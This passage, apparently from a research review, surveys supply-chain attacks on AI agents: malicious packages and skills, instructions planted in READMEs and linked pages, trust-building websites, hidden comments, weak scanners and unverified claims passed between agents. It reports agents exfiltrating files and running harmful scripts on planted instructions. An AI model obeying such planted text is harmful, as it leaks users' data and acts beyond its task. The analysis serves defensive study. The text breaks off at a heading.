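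That account may be incomplete. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*, found that automated jobs were stealing secrets from LiteLLM's repository 11 days before its bad release on 24 March, so the theft began before the Trivy labels changed. Trend Micro reports that in the same campaign, the attackers triggered the release process of another project, elementary-data. As in the 2020 SolarWinds breach, the victims received a properly signed product from the right supplier.

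The September attack on MemTensor went further into the agent. MemTensor makes software that gives agents a memory by saving notes from earlier sessions and retrieving them when they seem relevant. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) lists three compromised versions of MemTensor's plugin for the agent program OpenClaw and one of its Python package, MemoryOS. The plugin launched the malware whenever the agent started or recalled a memory, and on each recall it also handed over the text of the user's prompt. The Python package launched the same malware as soon as a program loaded it.

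The malware did not run during installation, so blocking install scripts did not stop it. The language model could not detect it either, because the malware never entered the context window. Users had chosen the plugin themselves, and for a while the malicious versions were the newest, so an ordinary install command could fetch one.

The attacker got MemTensor's publishing credentials by adding changes that made its automated release process reveal them. Antipov (2026) writes in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* that these changes were in short-lived branches and other places outside the main branch, and that nobody has confirmed how the attacker got permission to make them. The malware could republish itself on both npm and PyPI, but Aikido found no sign that it had done so. By 28 September, the malicious npm releases were gone, and PyPI again listed the previous version of MemoryOS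 as the latest.

On 17 November, someone published two harmful versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) explains that these versions added a start-up file that ran every time Python started in the environment where they were installed, even if no program used the package. Both versions were off PyPI 55 minutes after the first appeared. At the package's usual rate of about 41,000 downloads a week, that would mean a little over 200 downloads. The cause of the compromise was still unconfirmed when Read's report came out.

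### How far the payload was from what people reviewed

Across all of these cases, the number of links in the dependency chain mattered less than whether the harmful part was somewhere people look, although event-stream and xz alone might suggest that attackers hide their code in distant dependencies.

| Case | Links between the chosen item and the harmful code | Would the chosen item's public source have shown it? |
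| --- | --- | --- |
| event-stream | One or more | No, only a new dependency |
| Dependency confusion | None, but from the wrong registry | No, the company's own code was sound |
| xz | Two, for users of OpenSSH | No |
| ChainDrop | Up to three, for users of ESLint | No, for those users |
| MemTensor | None, for users of the plugin | Probably not in the main line of the code |
| agent-framework | None | Unknown |
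| ClawHavoc | None | Yes, for anyone who read the whole skill |

In four of the seven cases, the harmful code was in the item people had picked, or in something with the same name. Yet in at least five of the seven, a careful reading of that item's public source would probably have missed the harmful code. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so the proportions don't show how common each pattern is.

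Malicious code may be several links away from a project without the attacker having planned it that way. Going by npm's averages for 2018, a worm that infected a project's dependencies at random would hit an indirect one about 96% of the time. The maintainer of event-stream clearly did use distance to hide the code, but ChainDrop spread to whatever packages its stolen credentials gave it access to.

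Even a direct dependency can cause serious harm, and an attacker doesn't have to plant the flaw. Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in a logging library that many programs contained without their owners' knowledge, was unintentional.

ClawHavoc fits the pattern least well, because its skills were themselves harmful and anyone could read them. Still, people may read the wrong part of a skill. Liu and colleagues give the example of a calculator skill with an innocent description. Line 32 of its bundled script contains a command that gives a stranger control of the user's machine.

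## Whether agents question linked content less, and why

People often skip a skill's bundled script because reading it takes time. An agent can read the script and every page that a README links to in seconds, but this protects the user only if the agent also judges what it reads. There is fairly good evidence that agents check bundled scripts less than the instructions in front of them, but the evidence on linked pages is weaker. One or two links don't seem to make an agent more careful, though this doesn't show that they make it less careful.

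### Instructions up to five links away

*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers collected README files from 500 GitHub projects and wrote extra instructions telling an agent to send a private file to an outside server, which they ran. They put these instructions either in the README itself or in a file one to five links away, then had an agent work through the setup. An attack succeeded only if the private file reached the server, so it failed if the agent ignored the instruction, sent the wrong file or refused.

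The main agent was Claude Computer Use running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, so the results come from an agent several generations behind today's.

In one part of the study, Kao and colleagues ran seven trials for each kind of instruction at each depth. They report success rates such as 0.857, which are easier to judge as counts out of seven:

| What the planted text asked for | In the README | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
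| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upload a file through an application | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Share the uploaded file | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Delete the uploaded copy | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Copy a file to a server by command | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Delete the traces by command | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Send a file by email | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Delete the sent email | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

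The rise from 0.857 to 1 at one link comes from a single extra success. The rows for uploading, sharing and deleting probably come from the same runs, because the three actions appear in the paper as steps of one example, and the first two have identical counts at every depth.

The three ways of getting a file out (upload, copy and email) account for 21 trials at each depth. Of these, 13 succeeded with the instruction in the README, 15 with it one link away, 15 at two links, and 11, 10 and 9 at three, four and five. If depth had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between 13 and 15 would appear about three times in four. But 43 of 63 trials succeeded from zero to two links, against 30 of 63 from three to five, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about 3% of the time.

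Kao and colleagues also ran a larger version on three random samples of 200 README files and found the same pattern. Success was higher at shallow link depths than in the README itself, and it fell gradually beyond two links. With 600 runs at each depth, a difference of more than about five percentage points would probably be real. But the paper shows these results in a bar chart without listing the rates, so the size of the rise is hard to judge. Kao and colleagues also attribute the small groups of seven to the cost of running the agent and checking each result by hand, which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of runs in the larger version.

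The action an instruction requested mattered more than where the instruction was. Instructions to email a file succeeded in only one or two of seven trials at every depth, and the agent refused them much more often than instructions to upload or copy a file. It apparently treated email as suspicious but not uploads or copies, although all three would give a stranger the same file.

The depth results come from this one agent. To compare models, Kao and colleagues built a simulation in which an attack succeeded if the model called a function that would leak data. They gave 150 README files to each of four models (a Gemini model, GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and success rates ranged from 46% to 79%. Sonnet 3.7 was therefore not unusual in following planted instructions, but the comparison gives only one rate per model and doesn't measure the effect of depth. Getting a model to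 call a function in a simulation is also easier than getting a file off a real machine. Kao and colleagues also tested four agent systems. All four tried to carry out the instructions, but only Claude Computer Use got the file out. OpenDevin, for example, wrote the right command, but its isolated environment blocked the connection.

### Why success fell at greater depth

Success fell from 15 of 21 at two links to 9 of 21 at five. Kao and colleagues attribute this fall to the agent's growing awareness of a threat, but an agent that never opened the fourth or fifth file would have produced the same result. If the agent failed to follow about one in six of the links beyond the second, that would account for the whole fall (0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.6), without any change in how it treated the text it reached.

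The researchers recorded explicit refusals but don't say how often the agent reached the deepest file. The table gives one weak clue about this. At four links, copying a file by command worked in six of seven trials, while uploading it through an application worked in three of seven. Both instructions were the same number of links away, so a failure to follow every link wouldn't by itself explain the difference. Perhaps uploading takes more steps, and the agent was more likely to fail at one of them after a long chain. With only seven trials each, the difference could also be due to chance.

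A log of the files the agent opened would help settle this, because researchers could calculate the success rate among only the runs in which the agent had read the instruction. They could also place a harmless instruction, such as one to create an empty file, at the same depth to see how often the agent misses steps for ordinary reasons. Correcting for unopened files can only raise the rates for linked content, so the raw counts may understate how readily the agent obeyed a linked page it had read.

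### Limiting an agent to one link

Kao and colleagues recommend that agents follow at most one level of documentation links. They expect this to remove much of the opportunity for attack while leaving agents nearly as useful. But in their own results, attacks placed one link away were among the most successful. The rule would not hinder an attacker who can edit the README or a page it links to directly.

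The rule does help against someone who controls only a more distant page. If every page linked to ten new ones, an agent limited to one link could reach ten pages, while an agent allowed five could reach more than 111,000. Far fewer strangers could put text in front of the limited agent, even if depth had no effect on its caution.

How much the limit would hinder agents is uncertain, because the paper reports no test of agents working under it. It should have little effect on skills that follow the format's recommendation to link every secondary file directly from SKILL.md. A malicious skill with the same layout would work just as well under the limit.

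### Harmful text and harmful scripts

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful instructions that an agent reads with harmful scripts that it runs. The benchmark plants instructions in 23 skills and gives agents ordinary tasks that use those skills. The agents were Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, running on models current around the end of 2025.

Some of the instructions were plainly harmful, such as deleting an entire file system. Others were harmful only in some contexts. For instance, uploading a backup to an outside server is a data leak unless the organisation has approved that server.

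| Kind of instruction | Success with the harmful part in SKILL.md | Success with the harmful part in a bundled script |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depends on context | 53.8% | 71.8% |
| Plainly harmful | 53.7% | 62.8% |

The paper's text mentions an average increase of more than 30 percentage points, but its table gives increases of 18 and 9. Schmotz and colleagues say that in many cases the agent ran the script without checking it.

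Putting the harmful part in a script hides it and also leaves only a routine-looking step in SKILL.md. Both effects would make the script version more successful, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

More than half of the plain-text attacks, in which the harmful instruction was in the file the agent had loaded, also worked. Schmotz and colleagues point out that skills defeat a common defence. Developers can train a model to treat any command inside data as suspicious, such as an order in the middle of a bank statement. But a skill consists entirely of commands, so the agent has to tell bad instructions from good ones, often without knowing what the user's organisation allows.

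### Websites that help before they harm

A source can also gain an agent's trust through its own good record. *The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on coding agents. An agent with an office task searches for guidance and finds a website that offers five pieces of correct advice, each of which the agent can confirm on its own system. The site's last page then presents an unauthorised action that the task never requires, such as deleting data or sending a signed letter to an outside company, as the next step.

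The researchers built 56 scenarios from eight kinds of office work and seven kinds of harm. Each agent had up to two tries at a scenario, and the attack counted as successful if either try made the harmful change on the server. It succeeded in 85.7% of scenarios against Codex with GPT-5.5, 67.9% against ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash and 60.7% against QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus. Four established kinds of injection, which asked for the same actions without any prior help, had average success rates between 19.6% and 32.1%.

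Xu and colleagues then varied the number of helpful steps and, separately, removed parts of the final page's pitch.

| Version of the attack | Codex with GPT-5.5 | ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full attack, after five helpful steps | 85.7% | 67.9% |
| Same final page, no helpful steps | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Five helpful steps, no appeal to official rules | 12.5% | 41.0% |
| Five helpful steps, no official-looking branding | 29.0% | 43.0% |

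Prior help made a large difference, especially for Codex, but it did little alone. Without the appeal to official rules, Codex fell for the attack in only an eighth of scenarios, despite all five helpful steps. The rules influenced the agent even though it couldn't check them. Each part seems to depend on the others, so it would be wrong to credit the whole 60-point rise on Codex to earned trust.

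The rise may also have causes besides trust. An agent that has completed five steps has a longer context, is closer to finishing, and has repeatedly done what the last page said. These explanations could be tested by having one site give the help and an unrelated site make the final request. A similar success rate would suggest these other causes, while a much lower one would suggest that the agent was relying on that particular source. Xu and colleagues claim only that the agents showed trust-like behaviour, not that they trust as people do.

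An attacker may not need a trusted page to link to such a site. The researchers put purely helpful versions of their 56 sites on the public web and let ZCode search freely. It found the intended page in 46 scenarios and used its advice in 43.

### What explains the compliance

An agent may follow a bad instruction because it seems relevant to the task, because the agent gives it the authority of the page that linked to it, or because the harmful part is in a script the agent hasn't read. The experiments only partly separate these explanations.

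Unread scripts can't be the main reason attacks succeeded against the agents in Skill-Inject. The attacks already succeeded more than 50% of the time, and moving the harm into a script raised that rate by 9 to 18 percentage points.

Relevance to the task seems to help the attacker somewhat. In scenarios built by Xu and colleagues, explicit injections in the style of InjecAgent, an older benchmark, succeeded 16.1% of the time against Codex and 21.4% against ZCode. The final page on its own, which the researchers had fitted closely to the task, succeeded 25.0% of the time against Codex and 37.5% against ZCode. That page also had official branding and invented rules, so relevance probably accounts for only part of the gap. Schmotz and colleagues gave an agent four different tasks with the same skill and planted instruction, and found no significant difference in success. The instruction may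 have seemed about equally relevant each time, though, because all four tasks used that skill.

The evidence that authority matters is better. A skill's description sits in the system prompt, alongside the developer's instructions, from the moment the agent starts. Schmotz and colleagues found that adding a supporting sentence there raised average success across three models from 46.8% to 64.5%. It still rose, from 26.1% to 43.7%, when a security policy forbade the action. The skill's author wrote both pieces of text, but one was in a more privileged position. Repetition could explain some of the increase, because the agent read the idea twice.

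In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) came closest to isolating trust. They wrote 2,000 short conversations in which a user makes a claim that the assistant can't verify, each with two alternative replies. Both replies did what the user asked, but only one relied on the claim. The researchers used these pairs to learn an adjustment to a model's internal activity that makes the model more or less inclined to rely on what it is told. They then lowered this inclination while agents read user messages and tool outputs, some of which contained planted instructions.

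In the open model Qwen3.5-27B, the attack success rate fell from 33.6% to 7.1% at the strongest setting, but it didn't fall when the researchers adjusted only the user's messages. The planted text and its relevance to the task stayed the same, so the model's readiness to rely on tool output was at least part of why the attacks succeeded. The adjustment may also have made the model more doubtful in general, and at the strongest setting some models did worse on harmless tasks.

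In these experiments, authority came from the text's own claims, its position, its record of good advice or the model's general tendency to trust tool outputs, so they don't show that authority passes along a link. Success did not drop at the first link in the results from Kao and colleagues, which is consistent with an agent treating a linked page as part of the README but doesn't show that the link itself made the page more believable. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same page through a link from a trusted README, through a search result and directly from the user, then comparing how often they obey it.

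### How newer models behave

Leading models have become much harder to fool with planted instructions. In late 2025, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark of strong attacks run by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate within a hundred would be about 99%, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others.

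By July 2026, prompt injection attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack succeeded in any of Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios.

OpenAI's models have also improved, but they are still more vulnerable to attacks through retrieved content than to direct attacks by users. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions in retrieved content succeeded in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts, depending on the version of GPT-5.6. Direct attacks by a user succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts against the Sol version.

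Attack success rates depend heavily on who is attacking. OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in a copy of the test environment from a public competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. A low success rate may therefore partly reflect a weak attacker. These headline figures also don't separate pages that a user gave the agent from pages it reached through links.

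Some newer agents do check what they run. In *One Skill, Two Masters*, Hao, Min and colleagues (2026) observed that Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 inspects code added to a skill and rejects actions unrelated to the user's task. In one run, it created the requested calendar event, then read a supposed maintenance script and refused to run it because it would have deleted an unrelated file.

This caution was far from complete. Hao and colleagues ran 250 trials of an attack modelled on Skill-Inject's scripts. Sonnet 5.5 inspected the added code in 51.6% of them and expressed suspicion in 50.4%. The rates are close, so the agent probably noticed the problem in most of the runs where it inspected the code. With two tries for each combination of task and harm, the harm still occurred in 44.7% of cases. For this agent, failing to read code may be a bigger part of the problem than it was for older models,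 many of which followed harmful instructions in plain text. Inspection was much rarer, and harm more common, when the added code did something useful for the task.

Codex with GPT-5.5 was similarly uneven, following 16.1% of the explicit injections that Xu and colleagues tried but falling for the helpful websites in 85.7% of scenarios. An agent that resists most instructions that look out of place may therefore still follow most of those that look like the next step of its work.

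Newer models aren't always safer, either. Xu and colleagues also ran their full attack on ZCode with the older GLM-5.1, and it succeeded in 25.0% of scenarios, compared with 67.9% with GLM-5.3-Flash. They noticed that the older model did more checking on its own and rejected suspicious steps more often, while the newer one worked more efficiently. "Flash" usually marks a lighter, faster version of a model, so the difference may reflect size and speed as much as age.

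## Why reviewers and scanners miss content in secondary files

Besides the agent's own caution, a person may look through a skill before installing it, and a marketplace may run a scanner, a program that judges whether a skill or document is safe. People often don't open secondary files, or have less attention left when they do. Scanners can judge only the content they are given, which may not include those files.

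### Files at the end of the list

Much of the evidence about people comes from code review, in which programmers read a colleague's changes before adding them to a project. GitHub and similar tools list the changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's place in the list affects what reviewers find. They asked 106 people to review a change to five short files, with one bug in the first file and an unrelated bug in the last. For some participants, those two files were swapped.

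One bug was a condition that overlooked a case mentioned in the documentation. Of the 56 people who saw this file first, 34 found the bug (61%), compared with 18 of the 50 who saw it last (36%). The researchers describe this as 64% lower odds, which means the probability fell by about 41%. Position made less difference to the other bug, a missing line that sent the program into the wrong branch. 26 of 50 people found it when its file came first and 24 of 56 when it came last, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

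Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Over 70% thought the file's position hadn't affected whether they found either bug, so reviewers may not notice when their attention drops.

Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from popular Java projects. Only 26,685 had a review comment from a person. Files listed later got fewer comments, even after the researchers controlled for the size of each change and whether the file was a test. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) found that each additional file in a pull request lowers the odds that any given file gets a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate holds for pull requests of every size, ten more files lower the odds by about 60%.

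The effect on quality seems smaller. Rahman and colleagues found that 56.7% of files in first position were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in 30th position. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix, perhaps because reviewers comment most on difficult code. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer may read a file carefully and find nothing wrong to comment on.

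In all of this research, the files were already in front of the reviewer. But a person has to open a skill's reference file to read it, and has to go to another site to read a linked guide. Attention probably falls more steeply in these cases, but the studies didn't measure it.

### Code that only one person has seen

A developer who doesn't read a dependency's code may assume that its maintainers have reviewed it. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, measured how often that assumption is correct. They took up to ten recent updates from each of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on four registries, including npm and PyPI, and traced the changed lines back to the projects' public source code. They counted a change as reviewed if GitHub showed any sign that a second person had handled it, even if that person had only merged it.

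Even by this generous standard, the median update had 27.2% of its changed code reviewed. Maintainers had reviewed all of the changed code in 11.0% of updates and none of it in 36.5%. The median was 52.7% on PyPI and 5.9% on npm. The npm figure is probably too low because many npm packages contain code generated from the original source, and the researchers couldn't trace that code.

Small teams often seem to review outsiders' contributions but not one another's. Such reviews might stop a stranger's bad change, but not one made through a maintainer's stolen account or by someone like Jia Tan, who had already become a maintainer.

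In addition, 20.1% of updates contained at least one file that was missing from the public source code. Most of these files were probably harmless, such as compiled programs. But nobody could have found them by reviewing the public source, and the attackers behind event-stream and xz both exploited this.

### Links that people don't follow

The closest large measurement for linked pages comes from Wikipedia. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, recorded four weeks of visits to the English edition in spring 2019. On pages with at least one linked source, readers clicked on a source in 0.29% of page views. Of the 24 million web addresses cited, 93% received no clicks in those four weeks.

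Readers clicked on sources more often in short, low-quality articles. Piccardi and colleagues take this to mean that people mostly open sources when the article doesn't tell them what they want to know. If the same is true of software documentation, a thorough README would send fewer people to the pages it links to, and those who did go would be looking for more information rather than checking for errors.

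The rates themselves probably don't apply to people installing software, who have more at stake than someone looking up a date. But an agent may open a link whenever the task seems to require it. A linked installation guide could therefore have many agent readers and very few human ones, so a harmful change to it might go unreported for a long time.

### Readers with another task in mind

People can also read a harmful instruction without recognising it. Kao and colleagues gave 15 people at a European university three READMEs each, containing planted instructions like those the researchers had used against agents, and asked them to mark any sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing.

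No participant recognised a planted instruction as suspicious in any of the 45 reviews. In 24 reviews, participants noted nothing abnormal, and in 18 they commented only on grammar or awkward phrasing. In the other three, they expressed a vague sense that something other than the planted instruction was inappropriate. One example the researchers give is a comment about what looks like an ordinary contact address.

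Kao and colleagues asked participants to review for clarity rather than security because they wanted to know what people notice without prompting. Participants who had been told to look for attacks might have done much better. The sample was also small, and with no detections among 15 people, the true detection rate among similar readers could still be as high as about 18%. The researchers didn't vary link depth, so the study can't show whether people miss more in linked files than in the README.

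### Text that only the agent receives

A person who reads a README on GitHub may not see all of it, because GitHub turns the plain-text file into a formatted page and leaves out anything marked as a comment. Most agents read the original file, including the comments. In one harmless case, a contributor to the pandas-stubs project put a plan for an AI agent into a pull request and labelled it as invisible to human reviewers.

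Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched the READMEs of GitHub's two million most-starred repositories for hidden text. They found it in 5.1% of them, nearly always in comments. After removing duplicates and very short fragments, they gave the remaining 127,995 passages to a language model. It flagged 1,528 (about 1.2%) as able to steer an agent, regardless of the author's intent.

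When the researchers checked the flagged passages by hand, most turned out to be notes to human editors, disused text or marks left by documentation software. Only 107 repositories, about one in 19,000, had hidden text aimed at agents. In 80 of them the text was meant to influence what agents write, and in 23 it restricted what they may do. The other four contained two different attacks, each with a copy in a renamed repository. The true numbers could be somewhat higher, because nobody checked the passages that the model had classified as harmless.

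A README is a difficult place to plant an attack because only people with access to the project can change it. But anyone with an account can file an issue, such as a bug report, and many projects now use agents to sort new issues. Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks in hidden text among 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. Of these, 24 targeted an agent run by the project itself.

Such attacks are very rare, but they tend to stay in place. When the researchers checked again in November, 34 of the 43 were still online with their hidden text intact. Some were in issues that maintainers had closed, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent could still read them.

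The researchers also replayed the attacks against five current models with simulated tools. Four models never did what the attacker wanted, and the smallest did so in 8 of the 43 cases. None of the attacks worked once the comments were removed. But about two thirds of the text addressed to agents in issues, pull requests and comments came from projects coordinating their own agents, and removing every comment would also break that coordination.

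### What the detectors could see

Automated scanning seems an obvious answer because it can check the original file and avoids lapses in human concentration. Kao and colleagues tested eight detectors on three sets of READMEs: harmless ones, ones with a planted instruction, and ones with the instruction behind a link. The table shows the share of each set that each detector flagged as unsafe.

| Detector | Harmless | Instruction in the README | Instruction behind a link |
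| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| BanSubstrings (word list) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| BanCode (blocks code) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The falls for GPT-4o and o3 may reflect what the models could see rather than how carefully they examined linked content. The prompt asked each model only whether "the README file" was safe, and the paper doesn't say whether the models also received the linked file. If they didn't, they saw a README with nothing harmful in it except a link, and calling it safe was a reasonable answer.

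GPT-4o flagged 30% of the linked cases and none of the harmless documents, so perhaps the sentence containing the link sometimes looked odd. The paper doesn't give the number of documents in each set, but every rate is a multiple of 10%, which would fit sets of ten. Even with sets that small, a fall from nine flags to three would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the fall is probably real, though its cause is uncertain.

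Researchers could find out why scanners miss a linked file by giving each model the file alone, then with the README. If a model flagged the file nine times in ten, the problem would be that the scanner never fetched it, and a developer could fix that by having the scanner fetch whatever the agent would fetch. If the model flagged the file less often when it came with a README, the model would be trusting linked text too much. Newer models would probably do better than these on text they receive, but they would still miss problems in any file the scanner didn't fetch.

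The two simple filters still caught content placed behind a link, but only because they flagged nearly everything. The word list included "test", "hello" and "world", which appear in many ordinary programming guides.

Scanners for skills can have the same gap in coverage. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that can read a skill's main file, SKILL.md, and its scripts. When the researchers ran it on 138,133 public skills, it read only SKILL.md, because fetching every script would have exceeded GitHub's limit on how quickly a program can request files. The researchers say that malicious code is usually in the scripts, but a clean result from this scan covers only SKILL.md. Scanners also cleared AIR's fake skill.

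### Scanners that disagree

A marketplace can run several scanners in case one catches what another misses. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners that the ClawHub marketplace uses, across 67,453 skills. Its authors work for the foundation behind ClawHub and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. ClawHub also gives each skill an overall verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

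| Scanner | What it mainly examines | Flagged, all skills | Flagged, "clean" skills | Flagged, "malicious" skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VirusTotal | Known malware and bad reputations | 7.75% | 4.4% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in text and code | 6.57% | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | What the instructions would let an agent do | 48.7% | 32.7% | 6.8% |

Together, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the collection. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner and 468 skills by all three. In any pair of scanners, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the pairs scored between 0.045 and 0.082.

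The scanners look for different things, so a clean result from one is weak evidence of what another would find. For example, a skill that passes a malware check may still give an agent far too much power. Koc and colleagues describe all three scanners as examining a skill's own files and information about it, and say VirusTotal also checks the reputation of web addresses. They don't describe any of the scanners opening a linked guide to judge its instructions, so running all three might still leave secondary pages unread.

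The study can't show which scanner is most accurate, because no person checked the verdicts used to score them. A language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced those verdicts after it was given the scanners' results. VirusTotal's high score on malicious skills may therefore partly reflect how much weight the model gave to VirusTotal. The model also labeled 50 skills malicious that no scanner had flagged, based on other information such as where the skills came from.

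Many flags indicate risk rather than malice. One skill flagged as suspicious was a genuine remote control for Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, but it could also take commands through channels that its description didn't make clear. The skill isn't malware, but a user would want to know about those channels.

False alarms are a bigger problem when few skills are malicious. Chen and colleagues tested their scanner on 266 malicious skills they had made, mostly by adding attacks to real skills, and it caught 62%. In the large scan of public skills, it flagged 1.75%. Liu and colleagues confirmed about 0.16% of the skills in their own collection as malicious. If that share held everywhere, 100,000 skills would include 160 malicious ones. The scanner would catch about 100 of them but flag 1,750 skills in total, so about 94% of its alarms would be false. This is a rough estimate,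 since the scanner read whole packages in the first test and only main files in the second, but it fits the researchers' manual checks, which found that most of the highest-scoring public skills were legitimate security tools.

The same scanner did poorly when the harm depended on meaning. It caught 93% of the test skills that sent data to an outsider, but only 5 of the 12 that manipulated the agent in plain language. It caught none of the 11 that damaged the user's own files, because legitimate clean-up scripts use the same commands.

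### Instructions inside images

Some skills include screenshots or diagrams that show an agent what to do, and an attacker can write instructions into these too. *MMSKILLRISK* (2026) tested five public scanners, at their default settings, on 28 clean skills and 36 altered versions with harmful instructions in the images. The scanners flagged 2.8% to 11.1% of the altered skills and 3.6% to 14.3% of the clean ones.

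The five scanners flagged one, two, three, three and four altered skills, and each flagged the same number of clean ones. The percentages were lower for altered skills only because there were more of them. The researchers compared the warnings by hand and found that most concerned material already in the clean versions. The scanners mainly read text and code, so there is no sign that the altered images affected their results.

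### Who pays for a careful look

Much of this neglect makes sense for the people involved. In the ClawHub collection, about one skill in five came with files besides SKILL.md. Those skills had an average of 4.4 extra files containing about 21,000 characters, while a typical clean SKILL.md has about 4,000. A reviewer who read everything would therefore have five or six times as much to get through, before opening a single link. (A few very large skills probably raise that average.)

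Suppose that a linked guide takes five minutes to read and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. A careful reader would notice the problem 60% of the time, about as often as Fregnan and colleagues' participants found the first bug when its file came first. If she missed it, repairing the damage would take 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. Reading the guide would then save her 0.001 × 0.6 × 2,400 minutes on average, or about a minute and a half, which is less than the five minutes it takes to read, so she would be better off skipping it.

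But if 1,000 people rely on the same guide and one reader can warn the rest in time, her five-minute check saves the group up to 24 hours of work. The check is well worth doing for the group, though not for any one member. Each member also has less reason to check if they believe somebody else already has.

Everyone along the chain has some reason to believe that someone else has checked the guide. The README's author may expect the guide's owner to maintain it. The marketplace checks the files it hosts, the user relies on the marketplace's verdict, and the agent's developer expects users to install only skills they trust. Each of them may do their own part properly without anyone opening the guide. None of these studies measured how often people skip a check because they expect someone else to have done it. But Imtiaz and Williams found that more than a third of updates to the most popular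 packages on four registries had no sign of review by a second person, so people who expected such a review would often be wrong.

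## How bad content spreads when agents pass it on

In most of the experiments described so far, the agent that followed a bad page had read the page directly. In many systems, however, one agent searches, another summarises the results and a third carries out the plan. Any of them may also save notes for later sessions. The agent that acts may then see only another agent's account of the page.

### How a claim loses its source

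Suppose that a company's agents have to install a program on a server.

1. A search agent opens a forum page where a stranger claims that the program's makers approve of skipping its signature check. The agent reports the claim and adds that it couldn't verify it.
2. A second agent condenses this and a dozen other reports into one paragraph, which includes the sentence "The makers approve of skipping the signature check."
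3. The system saves a shorter version to memory: "Install without signature check (approved)."
4. A month later, another agent retrieves this note for a new task and follows it.

Only the stranger could have meant harm. The agents were shortening text as usual, and they kept the instruction because it was useful for the task. They left out the stranger and the failed verification as minor details. The last agent had no link to reopen and no sign that anyone had doubted the claim. It also received the note as part of the system's own memory, not as text from a web page. Ye and colleagues found that models judge text partly by how it sounds, so a note in an agent's own style may gain some authority from its wording alone.

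### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, took the term from an episode in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler could write to the system's billing file, but ordinary users couldn't. Users could also choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. According to lecture slides on *The Confused Deputy*, a user could name the billing file, and the compiler would overwrite it. The operating system allowed this because it checked only whether the compiler had permission to write there.

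The compiler had some authority from the user and some from the system, and nothing in the request showed which applied. The episode convinced Hardy that computers need capabilities, which are permissions that travel with a request. A user would give the compiler permission to write to a specific file, and she couldn't give a permission she didn't have.

An agent with tools is in the same position as the compiler. Britain's NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable" and considers this most serious when they can call tools. The news site The Record reported the agency's view that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't work for language models. Text on a web page has no permissions attached, and after a few handoffs it may not even include its writer's name. An agent that sends a file because another agent asked may be using the user's permissions on behalf of a stranger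 several handoffs back. Some containment designs try to reconnect requests with permissions by tracking permissions outside the model.

### What happens when a warning disappears

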